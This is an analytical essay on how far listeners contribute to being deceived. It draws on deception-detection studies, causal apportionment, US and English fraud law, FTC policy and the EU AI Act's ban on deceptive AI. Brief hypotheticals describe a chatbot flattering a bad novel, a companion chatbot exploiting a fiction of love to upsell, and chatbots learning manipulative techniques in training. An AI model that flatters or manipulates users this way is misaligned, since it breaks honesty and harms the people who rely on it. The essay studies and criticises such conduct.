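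Some psychologists doubt that people believe others by default. Street argues that listeners adapt to the information they have. When they have no good clues about a particular statement, they make an educated guess based on the fact that most people are honest. Neither Street's account nor Levine's makes the novice look especially foolish. It may never have occurred to him that the seller might be misleading him, as Levine's account suggests, or he may have guessed that the seller was honest because most people are, as Street's suggests.

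Distrust may not protect listeners much either. The mechanic avoided being deceived because she knew about gearboxes, not because she was suspicious by nature. Stel and van Dijk report an experiment in which inducing distrust made people less accurate at judging truths and deceits.

### The liar, the listener or the lie

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2008) combined 247 samples of people judging whether strangers were telling the truth. After correcting for chance, they found that the judges hardly differed in their ability to detect lies but did differ in how readily they believed people. The outcome of a judgment depended more on the liar's credibility than on any other individual difference. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018) replicated these findings, first with messages in a foreign language and then with native speakers.

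Unless researchers separate speakers from their messages, they can't tell whether a lie succeeded because of who told it or because of the lie itself. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, separated the two by using several messages from each speaker. Young (2023), in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?*, describes the method. Eighty people at Miami University each made four videos. They spoke honestly about someone they liked and someone they disliked, then pretended to dislike the first and like the second. Almost 3,000 judges each watched 16 videos and decided whether each statement was true, giving more than 45,000 judgments. The judges were correct about 51% of the time. They believed 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies.

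Volz and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy was due to differences between messages, speakers and judges. Messages explained 21% of it and judges less than 0.01%. They found no support for the idea that accuracy depends on the speaker.

Percentages like these measure only the effects of differences between listeners, so they don't show that listeners contribute almost nothing to being deceived. Every house contains oxygen, so oxygen explains none of the variation in which houses burn down, although no house could burn without it. Similarly, if all listeners are equally trusting, their trust explains none of the variation in who believes a lie, even if they would all have rejected it without that trust.

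Most of the 21% that Volz and colleagues attribute to messages reflects the listeners' tendency to believe. Of those 21 percentage points, 16.8 come from whether the message was true or a lie. We can roughly reproduce this figure from the tendency to believe. If each judgment scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average score is 0.71 for truths, 0.31 for lies and 0.51 overall. Truths and lies are each 0.20 away from the overall average, so the variance between them is 0.20², or 0.04. The total variance of the scores is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. Dividing 0.04 by 0.25 gives 16%.

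Suppose the same judges had watched the same videos but had been much less trusting, believing 51% of the truths and 49% of the lies. They would have been right about 51% of each, so whether a message was true would have explained none of the variation in accuracy, even though the messages were the same.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how easy someone is to deceive. If half of all statements are lies, a listener who believes 90% of them at random and one who believes 50% will both be right half of the time, but the first will fall for 90% of the lies and the second for 50%. Volz and colleagues found that differences between judges explained 12% of the variation in whether they called a message true or a lie. This is more relevant to the causal claim than the figure of under 0.01%, and it isn't trivial. Differences between judges would explain about 12% if, for example, half of them believed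 86% of statements and the other half believed 54%.

The effect of a speaker's credibility on accuracy can cancel out in the same way. People believe someone with an honest face whether she lies or tells the truth, so they miss her lies but judge her truths correctly. The finding that accuracy doesn't depend on the speaker is therefore compatible with Bond and DePaulo's finding that credibility matters. But Young reports that speakers also differed very little in how often people believed them, so some disagreement remains. The speakers in the videos were all young adults, many of them psychology students, and a sample that included professional fraudsters might have given a different result.

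The judges also couldn't do most of the things that set the mechanic apart from the novice. They watched brief videos about a stranger's feelings and couldn't ask questions, consult records or test anything. The experiment therefore couldn't show how much expertise helps a listener, because the videos covered nothing the judges could be experts on.

### Why the causes may have no separate shares

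Even a perfect experiment might not be able to tell us what share of a false belief is due to the listener, because causes can interact, so that the effect of one depends on the other. This could happen if, as Levine (2022) suggests, people are more likely to accept false political information that they have heard repeatedly and that fits their social surroundings and existing beliefs. Whether a claim fits someone's beliefs depends on both the claim and the person.

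Suppose a fraudster or a chatbot either makes a claim plainly or tailors it to the listener's hopes and worries. The following invented figures show how often a listener ends up with a false belief.

| | Wary listener | Trusting listener |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | 5% | 15% |
| Tailored claim | 10% | 60% |

A plain claim misleads 5% of wary listeners. Trust alone adds 10 percentage points, and tailoring alone adds 5. If these effects simply added up, a tailored claim would mislead 20% of trusting listeners, but it misleads 60%. The other 40 points arise only when the claim is tailored and the listener is trusting, so they can't be attributed to the speaker or the listener alone.

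The listener's trust adds 10 points if the claim is plain and 50 if it is tailored, and neither figure is more correct than the other. Averaging them gives 30 points for trust. The same method gives 25 for tailoring, and the two averages add up to the full rise of 55 points. However, averaging splits equally the 40 points that arise only when trust and tailoring are combined, and it doesn't show that each caused 20 of them.

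Even the figure of 40 points depends on how we expect the effects to combine. Trust triples the risk from a plain claim, and tailoring doubles the risk for a wary listener. If the effects multiplied, we would predict 5% × 3 × 2 = 30%, leaving 30 points to explain rather than 40.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point in 1974 about attempts to divide the causes of a trait between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each of them laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built. Lewontin also argued that an analysis of variance applies only to the population and range of environments studied. The percentages can change when the population or environments change, even if the causes work as before.

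With the invented figures in the table, suppose every claim is tailored and half of the listeners are trusting. Differences between listeners then explain about 27% of the variation in who forms a false belief, and differences between claims explain none. If instead every listener is trusting and half of the claims are tailored, differences between claims explain about 22% and differences between listeners explain none. One researcher might report that deception depends on the listener and another that it depends on the message, although the four probabilities are the same in both cases.

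We can still ask what would happen if we changed only one thing. Where claims are tailored and listeners are trusting, making the listeners wary would reduce false beliefs from 60% to 10%, a fall of 50 points. Making the claims plain would reduce them to 15%, a fall of 45. The two falls add up to 95 points, more than the original 60, so they can't be shares of a total. They also don't show which change would be better. Wary listeners would probably reject more honest claims too, a drawback the table doesn't include.

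People who regard trust as only a background condition can accept all of these figures. We usually say that a dropped match caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen, because the oxygen is always there. If Levine is right, ordinary trust is similar, since nearly everyone has it and communication depends on it. But listeners sometimes contribute more than ordinary trust. Suppose three friends had warned the novice that this seller had cheated them, and he had still believed everything the seller said. We would then naturally list his credulity among the causes of his loss, whether or not we also blamed him for it. We can't determine where ordinary trust ends from probabilities alone, because that depends on how much checking we expect of a listener. We expect a car dealer who buys from another dealer to look under the bonnet, but we don't expect a child to inspect the brakes on a second-hand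 bicycle.

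## What does the law require of the person who was deceived?

When someone loses money by believing a lie, either the speaker or the listener must bear the loss, so courts have to decide how much checking to expect of a listener. In the United States, the victim can usually sue for the tort of deceit, which courts also call fraud. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim damages.) The Delaware Supreme Court's *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith* (2026) lists five things the victim has to prove:

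1. the speaker made a false representation;
2. the speaker knew it was false;
3. the speaker intended it to make the listener act;
4. the listener acted in justifiable reliance on it;
5. the listener suffered damage.

The first three requirements concern the speaker and the last two concern the listener. The car seller tried to deceive the mechanic, but she has no claim because she never relied on anything the seller said.

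The seller probably couldn't defeat the novice's claim by pointing out that "It has never needed a garage" was literally true. Under *Misrepresentation* (2021), a set of Massachusetts model jury instructions, sellers don't have to volunteer information, but anyone who speaks about a matter must disclose all the important facts they know about it. For example, a homeowner who knows the septic system will soon need replacing must say so if they tell a buyer that it works.

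Under the same instructions, a speaker can be liable without intending to deceive, if they intended the listener to rely on the statement and either knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Michael, who vouched for a bridge without having any opinion about its safety, could therefore be liable if the bridge collapsed and Gertrude lost her car. Massachusetts also counts speakers as reckless if they believed what they said but could easily have found out that it was false. The dealer might then be liable for the chatbot's answer if a quick check would have revealed the gap in the service record, assuming the chatbot's words count as the dealer's own.

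### Loss without reliance

A lie can cost people money without deceiving them. In *The Place of Reliance in Fraud* (2006), Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky describe *Rosen v. Spanierman*, a New York case in which an art dealer allegedly lied to a couple about who had painted a picture. The wife's mother paid the $15,000 bill as an anniversary present. She would not have paid without the lie, but nobody had passed it on to her, so her fraud claim failed. In another case, a man lost his job because someone had lied about him to his employer. He had no fraud claim either, because the lie had deceived his employer, not him.

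Reliance is therefore more than a causal link between the lie and the loss. Goldberg and colleagues argue that deceit protects people's interest in making certain decisions free from other people's misinformation, and that a lie doesn't interfere with this interest until someone relies on it. So for this tort, courts accept something like the definition claim, that nobody commits deceit unless a listener believes the statement and acts on it. This may seem harsh on the mother, who lost as much as she would have if the dealer had lied to her directly. Other claims can cover such losses, and she might have sued for breach of contract, though she apparently left it too late.

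The listener doesn't need to have heard the lie from the liar. If a company's owner lies to an investor about what the company is worth, and the investor repeats the lie to a friend who then buys shares, the friend has relied on the owner's lie and may be able to sue.

### Justifiable and reasonable reliance

Most American courts also ask whether the listener was entitled to rely on the statement. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, requires reliance to be "justifiable" (section 537). Some courts instead require it to be "reasonable", which can be much harder to prove.

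This difference decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Field v. Mans* (1995). William and Norinne Field had sold property to a company controlled by Philip Mans, who personally guaranteed $187,500 that the company still owed them. If the company transferred the property without their consent, the whole debt would fall due at once. The company transferred it, and the next day Mans wrote asking them to waive their rights under this clause, without mentioning that the transfer had already happened. The Fields offered to do so for $10,500, Mans offered $500, and the correspondence ended. Property prices then fell, and Mans filed for bankruptcy in 1990. The Fields' lawyer found the transfer in the public register only after the filing.

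Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but not those the debtor obtained by fraud. The bankruptcy court accepted that Mans's letters were misleading and that the Fields had relied on them, but ruled against the Fields because a prudent person would have checked the register. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fields had to show only that their reliance was justifiable, and it sent the case back to the lower courts.

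Under the *Restatement*, a listener can be justified in believing a factual statement that an investigation would have disproved (section 540). For example, if a seller says that nobody has a mortgage on a piece of land, the buyer may rely on the seller's word even if the buyer could have discovered an unpaid mortgage by walking across the street to the registry. But listeners can't recover if the statement was obviously false (section 541), as when someone sees a one-eyed horse and then buys it as "sound".

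What is obvious depends on the listener. The *Restatement* adds that an experienced horseman might notice at first glance a defect that a person who knows nothing about horses would miss. If the mechanic had bought the car, she would probably have lost in court, because she had heard the gearbox and knew what the noise meant. The novice could have heard the same noise and still won. If the law instead required reasonable reliance, the court would ask what an ordinary careful buyer would have done. If careful buyers get used cars inspected, the novice might recover nothing.

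Justifiable reliance isn't always the easier test, because it expects more of experts than of other people. And the more absurd a statement was, the more a court will doubt that the listener believed it. But as the U.S. Supreme Court put it, "Naifs may recover", so a foolish listener who did believe the statement can still win.

By the Court's count, 46 states had settled on a standard by 1978. Five required reasonable reliance, five required only actual reliance, and 36 required something in between, usually called justifiable reliance. These names don't always match what courts do. The Court put Massachusetts among the 36, but under the state's current *Misrepresentation* instructions, juries decide whether "a reasonable person" in the listener's circumstances would have relied on the statement. The instructions also tell juries that the listener had no duty to investigate, which sounds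 much more like the older standard.

### What counts as important

The false statement must also be *material*. USLegal's *Justifiable Reliance Law and Legal Definition* reproduces the *Restatement*'s rule (section 538), under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. A fact is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this particular listener considers it important, even though a reasonable person wouldn't.

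Suppose a buyer tells the seller that she would never own a car built on a Friday. The seller knows this one was, but says it was built on a Tuesday. Most buyers wouldn't care, but the statement is material to her and the seller knows it. The *Restatement*'s example is an astrologer who uses the horoscopes of a company's officers to persuade a believer to buy its shares. The Massachusetts instructions leave out this second route and tell juries to ignore what the listener personally considered important.

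The *Restatement*'s rule seems better, because otherwise people could safely exploit any belief that was strange enough. The rule also depends on both the speaker and the listener. The lie about Friday would be immaterial if the buyer didn't have the superstition, or if the seller had no reason to suspect that she did.

### A careless buyer and a dishonest seller

*Paragon Metals* tested how much carelessness the law excuses in a wealthy listener with expert help. In August 2018, the private equity firm Stellex approached Michael Smith, who had founded the car-parts maker Paragon and still ran it. ZF and Fiat Chrysler were two of Paragon's biggest customers. ZF used Paragon's brackets in transmissions, some of which it sold to Fiat Chrysler.

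That same month, both customers told Smith they would buy fewer brackets. He included this in a revised sales forecast, which he sent to Stellex in October. In November, ZF wrote to him that Fiat Chrysler was cancelling one type of transmission, so ZF would need fewer brackets, and he also learned that Paragon would no longer be ZF's only supplier. These changes would cost Paragon more than $4 million in revenue in 2019 alone, but Smith didn't update the forecast again.

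He did take steps to hide the news. He promised ZF a $300,000 rebate and got it to remove the lower volumes from a contract amendment. He then had an overseas affiliate pay the rebate so it wouldn't appear in Paragon's books, and he threw his work phone in the trash.

Stellex spent $1 million on professional advisers, who had access to over 10,000 documents, but it missed several warnings:

- In a draft document, it found a crossed-out note that mentioned a letter from ZF about buying less. Smith explained that ZF would simply order more of one bracket and less of another. Stellex accepted this and didn't ask for the letter.
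- It planned to ask ZF about the expected decrease, but at the meeting asked only whether business was "still good". ZF said that it was, with some "noise" in the volumes.
- After talking to Fiat Chrysler, it wrongly thought that the company's orders would stay the same in 2019.
- About a month before the sale closed, an employee of Smith's drafted an email to Stellex with ZF's letter attached. Smith removed the letter and referred to it in a few bullet points instead. Stellex didn't read the email.

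In the sale agreement, Smith warranted that he knew of no plans by the main customers to reduce their purchases, apart from changes in the ordinary course of business. The sale closed in January 2019 for $100 million. Stellex learned about Fiat Chrysler's plans the next day. It soon defaulted on the loan it had used to finance the purchase and had to put another $37 million into Paragon.

The trial court found that Smith's warranties were false and that he had intended to defraud Stellex, but still ruled for Smith. It held that Stellex had been wilfully blind to the truth, so its reliance was not justifiable.

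On 1 July 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed this part of the decision and sent the case back for the trial court to consider damages. A person is wilfully blind only if they believe that something is probably true and then take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Stellex had been "perhaps naïve", but it had asked questions, and Smith had answered them untruthfully. The email that Stellex ignored also included a promise that Smith would go through the items with it ten days later. The agreement did not require Stellex to investigate well. It included a statement that Stellex had investigated "to its satisfaction", which the court read as part of a promise not to sue over statements made outside the contract.

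Stellex's carelessness almost certainly contributed to its loss, since anyone who had read the email and asked for the letter would have discovered the cancellation. The court accepted that Stellex could have done better but didn't treat this as a reason to let Smith keep his gains. It also judged Stellex's trust partly by what Smith had done to encourage it. Whether a listener has ignored a warning sign depends on whether the speaker has explained it away.

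The case may not help every careless listener. Smith had given a written warranty about what went wrong, and one purpose of a warranty is to save the buyer from checking. Stellex couldn't have sued based only on Smith's explanation about the brackets, because it had given up such claims in the contract.

### Did American law take a wrong turn?

In *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit* (2018), the law professor Mark Gergen argues that courts should never have turned the requirement of justifiable reliance into one of reasonable reliance. A fraudster in the United States can now escape liability by persuading a court that no reasonable person would have fallen for the fraud, whereas in England the victim's foolishness is no defence.

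Gergen thinks this happened by accident. Courts used to require that the speaker intended this particular listener to rely on the statement in the way the listener did. That rule sometimes protected dishonest people. In a Michigan case, a company's officers published false information to sell its bonds. Investors who read the same information and bought the company's shares instead couldn't recover their losses because they weren't the intended victims. To prevent such results, reformers extended liability to listeners whose reliance the speaker had "reason to expect".

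The old rule, which required that the speaker intended the listener to rely on the statement, explained why unreasonable reliance mattered. If a listener draws a silly conclusion, the speaker probably didn't intend it. Someone who shows a buyer a one-eyed horse and calls it sound probably means that it is sound apart from the eye. The listener could rebut this by proving that the speaker had deliberately exploited their foolishness. When intended reliance was no longer necessary, judges needed another explanation for the rules on unreasonable reliance, and many concluded that the law expected listeners to be reasonable.

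Under the old approach, even a very gullible listener could win. Albert Hyma, a history professor at the University of Michigan, believed the Reverend Lillian Lee could speak to the dead. She told him the spirits vouched for a letter from a stranger in a Mexican prison, who promised a large reward in return for $8,500. Hyma mortgaged his house to raise the money, and the letter turned out to be a hoax. The trial court dismissed his claim because he had acted "with his eyes open". The Michigan Supreme Court reinstated it in 1953, and he eventually received $4,000.

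Gergen contrasts this with a 2011 lawsuit by twelve graduates of Thomas M. Cooley Law School, also in Michigan. The school had advertised that about 80% of its recent graduates had jobs, at an average salary of roughly $50,000. It didn't disclose that the 80% included part-time, temporary and non-legal work, or that the average covered only the small percentage of graduates who had reported a salary. The plaintiffs alleged that fewer than 25% had found full-time, permanent legal jobs.

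A federal court dismissed the case before the graduates could demand the school's internal documents. It held that they had unreasonably relied on "two bare-bone statistics" in choosing a law school with such low admission standards, and an appeals court agreed. Under the old rule, they could at least have looked for evidence that the school meant to mislead them. Gergen concedes that they might still have lost, because many law schools reported their figures the same way. But it is odd for a school to publish job statistics for applicants and then argue that no sensible applicant would have relied on them.

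Gergen would bring back the requirement of intended reliance and treat unreasonableness only as evidence of the speaker's intentions. This would protect Hyma but would again leave out the investors who bought shares. A hybrid rule might protect both by making speakers liable for any reliance they intended, however foolish, and for any other justifiable reliance they had reason to expect. But courts would have to let more weak claims go ahead, since a plaintiff often can't prove what a speaker intended without seeing the speaker's documents.

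### Rules that don't need a victim

Some laws apply even if a message hasn't fooled anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled or that the business meant to mislead them. Its test therefore fits the adjective "deceptive" as discussed earlier, whereas deceit, like the verb "deceive", requires that someone was actually deceived.

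Under this test, the chatbot's sentence about the garage could be deceptive even though nothing was trying to mislead the novice. If reasonable consumers understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. But the FTC doesn't protect consumers against every misunderstanding. A bakery can sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few customers think it comes from Denmark.

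When a business aims its message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It would judge an advert for a miracle cure aimed at terminally ill people by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill patient. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the business intended it. A seller who wanted buyers to hear "nothing is wrong with the car" would have difficulty arguing that they had misread the sentence.

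Criminal law requires even less of the listener, but it still requires the speaker to intend to deceive. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the federal laws against mail, wire and bank fraud cover only material falsehoods, but that prosecutors don't have to prove justifiable reliance or damage. These laws punish the scheme to defraud, whether or not it works. A private claim based on the same laws may still require proof of reliance. Goldberg and colleagues describe a suit by property owners who said that a manufacturer had lied to builders and officials about its plumbing pipes. The owners conceded that they had not relied on the lies, even indirectly, and lost.

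Investors in public companies must still have relied on the deception, but they don't have to start by proving it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders who had sold their shares too cheaply sued a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks. Few of them could have proved that they had relied on the denials. The Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that they had, on the theory that share prices in an efficient market reflect public statements, so an investor who trusts the price relies indirectly on what the company has said. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that a shareholder would have sold anyway.

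### The European ban on deceptive AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act combines several of these approaches. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Amendments adopted in July 2026 did not change this wording, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

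The words "or the effect" suggest that nobody has to have intended the distortion, and under recital 29 of the Act, the provider need not have intended the harm either. But the technique must be subliminal or *purposefully* manipulative or deceptive, and the article doesn't make clear whose purpose matters. Grammatically, the AI system uses the technique, which again raises the question of whether a machine can have an aim. If a company designed a chatbot to win customers' trust by posing as a human friend, the technique would seem purposeful on any reading. But if a chatbot learned the same technique in training without anyone intending it, the answer would depend on whether training can give a technique a purpose.

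Under either view, the dealer's chatbot probably falls outside the ban because it only repeats an incomplete record. The novice's $2,000 loss also might not be "significant harm".

The article also seems to require that the technique changed someone's decision. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission interprets this more loosely in its guidelines, which require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the technique and a *potential* distortion of behaviour. The guidelines' examples of systems that the ban could cover include chatbots that impersonate other people, according to the law firm Wiggin.

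### Compensation and prevention

The table compares what these rules require of the speaker and the listener.

| Rule | Does it need an aim? | Actual or likely belief? | Whose standard of belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit with justifiable reliance | The speaker must intend, or at least have reason to expect, reliance on a statement they know is false or are reckless about | Actual | This listener's, given their knowledge and abilities |
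| Deceit with reasonable reliance | Same | Actual | A reasonable person's |
| Deceit as Gergen would have it | The speaker must intend this reliance | Actual | Nobody's; unreasonableness is only evidence of what the speaker intended |
| FTC policy | No | Likely | A reasonable consumer's, or a reasonable member of the targeted group's |
| Federal criminal fraud (*Neder*) | Yes, an intention to defraud | Neither, but the falsehood must be material | That of the people the scheme addresses, in judging what could influence them |
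| Securities fraud (*Basic*) | An intention to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Courts presume reliance through the market price | The market's |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No aim to distort behaviour, but the technique must be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | An actual change of decision on the wording, a potential one under the guidelines | The text sets no reasonable-person standard |

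The rules differ largely because they serve different purposes. A court that awards compensation takes money from one person and gives it to another, so it needs to know whom the speaker misled and what that person lost as a result. If the law didn't require reliance, the collector who would have bought the car at any price could get $2,000 back for a lie that didn't affect the purchase. Because the court is looking back at one person's case, it can also ask what that person knew and could have noticed.

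A regulator that wants to prevent deception has to act before it knows who the victims will be, so it can't examine their individual beliefs. It has to ask how a typical member of the audience would react. Waiting for victims to sue wouldn't work well. If a false advert makes 100,000 customers overpay by $10 each, they lose $1 million in total, but hardly any would go to court for $10.

The speaker's intention also matters more when the remedy is harsher. An order to correct an advert burdens an honest business relatively little, so the FTC doesn't have to prove bad intentions. Making a speaker pay for all of a careless listener's loss is harder to justify unless the speaker was dishonest or reckless. Prison is harsher still, so criminal fraud requires an intention to defraud, though it doesn't require a victim who believed anything.

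## Does a careless or willing listener share the fault?

A court that asks whether reliance was justifiable usually gives the novice back all of his $2,000 or none of it. Many people would judge the sale less starkly. They would put most of the blame on the seller and a little on the novice, who bought a used car without an inspection. The fault claim turns this reaction into a general rule. The argument for it goes as follows:

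1. The listener's credulity helped to cause the harm.
2. People answer for what they help to cause.
3. So the listener shares the blame with the speaker.

The first premise is often true, at least if credulity means more than ordinary trust. The second is false as it stands. If the novice's sister drove him to the seller's house and his bank lent him the money, both helped to cause his loss, but neither did anything wrong. A person is at fault only if they fall short of a standard they should have met. The novice owed the seller no duty to be careful, so the standard must concern how well he looked after himself. Murphy (2016), in *Misleading Appearances in the Tort of Deceit*, calls this failing an unreasonable lack of self-regard.

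Suppose the novice was at fault for ignoring three friends' warnings about this seller. It doesn't follow that the seller is any less to blame. If the seller's brother had posed as a satisfied previous owner, we would blame each brother for the whole fraud rather than halve the seller's guilt. Likewise, we can criticise the novice for carelessness without blaming the seller any less. It would be odd if the warnings, which the seller may not even have known about, made his conduct any better.

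Financial loss, unlike blame, is a fixed sum to be divided. If the novice has to bear $600 of a $2,000 loss, the seller pays only $1,400. People who move from asking who should pay to asking who is to blame may assume that blame divides the same way. Courts have to set the percentages by comparing how badly each side behaved, because causes that interact have no unique shares to measure.

### How courts divide the loss

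Courts in most American states reduce an injured person's damages in proportion to that person's own fault, a rule called comparative fault. They have been reluctant to do this when the other side acted deliberately.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered this question in a deceit case, *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002). The Law Gazette's *Banking law* sets out the facts. Standard Chartered had agreed to pay a company called Oakprime for a cargo of bitumen if the cargo was shipped by 25 October 1993. The cargo was late, so Oakprime's managing director, Arvind Mehra, arranged for a false date on the shipping document. The bank paid $1,155,000.

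Standard Chartered hadn't behaved well either. It knew that Oakprime had handed in some of the paperwork after another deadline, but it paid anyway. It then asked a second bank, Incombank, to reimburse it, and wrote that the documents had arrived on time, which an employee knew was false. Incombank refused to pay because of other errors, which Standard Chartered had missed. Standard Chartered therefore lost its money partly because its attempt to deceive Incombank failed.

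Lord Hoffmann agreed that Standard Chartered had been careless, but held that this did not reduce its damages. He reasoned that if a claimant would have kept his money had he known about the lie, "it does not matter that he also held some other negligent or irrational belief". He also relied partly on the history of a 1945 Act that allows English courts to reduce damages for a claimant's own fault. He read the Act as covering only conduct that the common law already treated as contributory negligence, a defence it had never allowed against deceit.

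Murphy objects that this explains the rule without justifying it. Courts do reduce damages for carelessness *after* a deceit, because victims have to limit their losses. If the novice discovered the fault and then drove the car until the gearbox seized, he couldn't make the seller pay for the extra damage. Murphy sees no sound principle for excusing a victim's carelessness before the deceit but not afterwards.

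Whether the novice knows about the gearbox does seem to make a relevant difference. Once he knows, the seller's words no longer influence him. Before the sale, the seller wanted him not to check, so a seller who says "You should have checked" is faulting him for responding as intended. This defence of the rule fits *Standard Chartered* itself less well, since Mehra's lie about the shipping date didn't make the bank overlook late paperwork.

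A listener's carelessness counts for more if the speaker was careless rather than dishonest. Under section 552A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who negligently relies on a negligent misstatement can't recover any of the resulting financial loss. The Connecticut Superior Court followed this rule in *Steele v. Hartford Hospital* (1992). An employee claimed that a hospital had carelessly misdescribed the terms of a job, and the judge allowed the hospital to argue that the employee had been negligent in relying on the description.

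Other courts reduce the damages instead of refusing them. Klein (2006), in *Comparative Fault and Fraud*, describes how car dealerships sued the *Hartford Courant* over what the newspaper had told them about advertising rates. Connecticut's Supreme Court held in 1995 that the dealerships' negligence should not defeat their claim entirely. Reducing the damages seems fair when both sides failed in the same way. If a dealer didn't check its records and the novice didn't book an inspection, we can sensibly compare the two lapses.

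Under American fraud law, however, victims who can't prove they were justified in relying on a false statement recover nothing. In one of Klein's examples, a man said that bank employees had falsely told him they had insured his wife's life. He lost because he admitted that he could have read the insurance documents and hadn't. Klein would let a jury compare his carelessness with the bank's alleged dishonesty and award him part of his loss. Victims whose reliance was justified would still recover their full loss.

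Michael Green (2006), in *Apportionment, Victim Reliance, and Fraud*, points out that comparing fault in this way would increase what fraud victims receive. People who object to comparative fault for deliberate wrongs usually worry that it will reduce it. The table shows what the novice would recover under each rule if a jury put 30% of the fault on him. For simplicity, it treats careless and unjustified reliance as the same.

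| Rule | Reliance justified | Reliance unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| American fraud law | $2,000 | $0 |
| American fraud law with Klein's change | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| English deceit | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Negligent misstatement under section 552A | $2,000 | $0 |
| Negligent misstatement where courts compare fault over reliance | $2,000 | $1,400 |

In a state that follows the first and last rows, a careless buyer would get $1,400 from a dealer who made an honest mistake and nothing from one who lied. Green thinks courts would find this hard to justify.

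Klein argues that the present rule may not deter fraud enough, since fraudsters can keep what they take from careless people. But under Klein's proposal, the seller would still keep $600. Deterrence therefore seems to favour the English rule, which leaves the seller with nothing. Full compensation might give buyers less reason to check, though probably not much less, because many fraudsters disappear or run out of money before anyone sues them.

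### True words and false conclusions

A narrower version of the claim that listeners share the fault applies only when a speaker misleads with true statements and the listener draws the false conclusion. The philosopher Jonathan Adler set out the argument in 1997 that rational people are responsible for their inferences, as they are for their actions, so a misled listener bears a responsibility that the victim of a lie does not. The legal scholar Stuart Green calls this principle *caveat auditor*, or "let the listener beware". If it is right, misleading someone may be less bad than lying to them.

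But these inferences aren't really optional, as Adler also recognised, because conversation depends on them. If Grice's driver refused to conclude that the garage round the corner might be open, he would be obtuse rather than careful.

Saul discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows he was killed soon afterwards. To spare her, the doctor could lie and say, "He's fine," or mislead her by saying, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine." Many people think the second answer is better. Perhaps it is, but surely not because the woman would be partly at fault for believing her son was alive.

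Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, concludes that misleading is no better than lying, other things being equal, except in certain very special contexts. Sam Berstler has since defended misleading on the ground that liars, unlike misleaders, are unfair to the other members of their linguistic community. Viebahn replies that some lies don't involve this unfairness. Even if Berstler's argument succeeds, it doesn't support blaming the listener, because it concerns what speakers owe to everyone who shares their language.

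The US Supreme Court case *Bronston v. United States* (1973) is the best-known test of *caveat auditor*. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was answering questions under oath about his company's bankruptcy when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal account, when he had once kept a large one in Geneva. A jury convicted him of perjury. The Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the answer was literally true, and held that it was the lawyer's job to notice that Bronston hadn't answered the question and to ask again.

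The courtroom example is the strongest case for *caveat auditor*, because the lawyer was a trained questioner in an adversarial hearing and could have insisted on a direct answer. A courtroom is therefore a good candidate for one of Saul's special contexts. The novice had none of these advantages, and the Court distinguished sworn testimony from casual conversation, in which people might reasonably take such an answer as a no.

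Even in *Bronston*, the lawyer's mistake doesn't make the answer more honest. The Court was deciding what counts as perjury, and it acknowledged that Bronston may have been deliberately evasive. The creditors stood to lose from the missed question, but their lawyer was the one asking the questions. If Bronston set out to mislead them, they have reason to be annoyed with their lawyer as well as with him.

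### Listeners who want to be fooled

Some listeners make themselves easier to fool because they want the message to be true. Suppose the woman who showed her bad novel to a chatbot already suspected it was bad. She asked the chatbot because she knew it would be kinder than her friends, and she stopped reading when it began to list weaknesses. She seems partly responsible for her false belief. If she then spends her family's savings on publishing the book, they can fairly blame her.

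But a listener can want good news without agreeing to hear falsehoods. If the novelist had told the chatbot, "Pretend you're a critic who adores this," she would have no complaint about the praise and probably wouldn't believe it. A magician's audience agrees to be fooled in this way. The novelist asked for an opinion and hoped it would be favourable, but she didn't give the chatbot permission to make one up.

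Permission also has limits. Someone who asks a companion chatbot to say that it loves them has agreed to a fiction about love, but not to the chatbot using that fiction to sell them a more expensive subscription.

In a 2002 article about robot pets, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that owners can benefit much from these pets only by deluding themselves about what they are, which breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately. He also thought it unethical to design robots that encourage the delusion, so the owner's fault did not excuse the maker. Coeckelbergh similarly gives users some responsibility for the illusions they help to perform. Such criticism makes little sense for someone with dementia who can no longer tell a doll from a baby.

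Other listeners do nothing to invite a deception. Speakers such as email scammers pick them because they are easy to fool. A victim's carelessness can't reduce the speaker's blame, because otherwise a scammer could become less guilty by seeking out more careless victims. If anything, singling out trusting people makes a deception worse.

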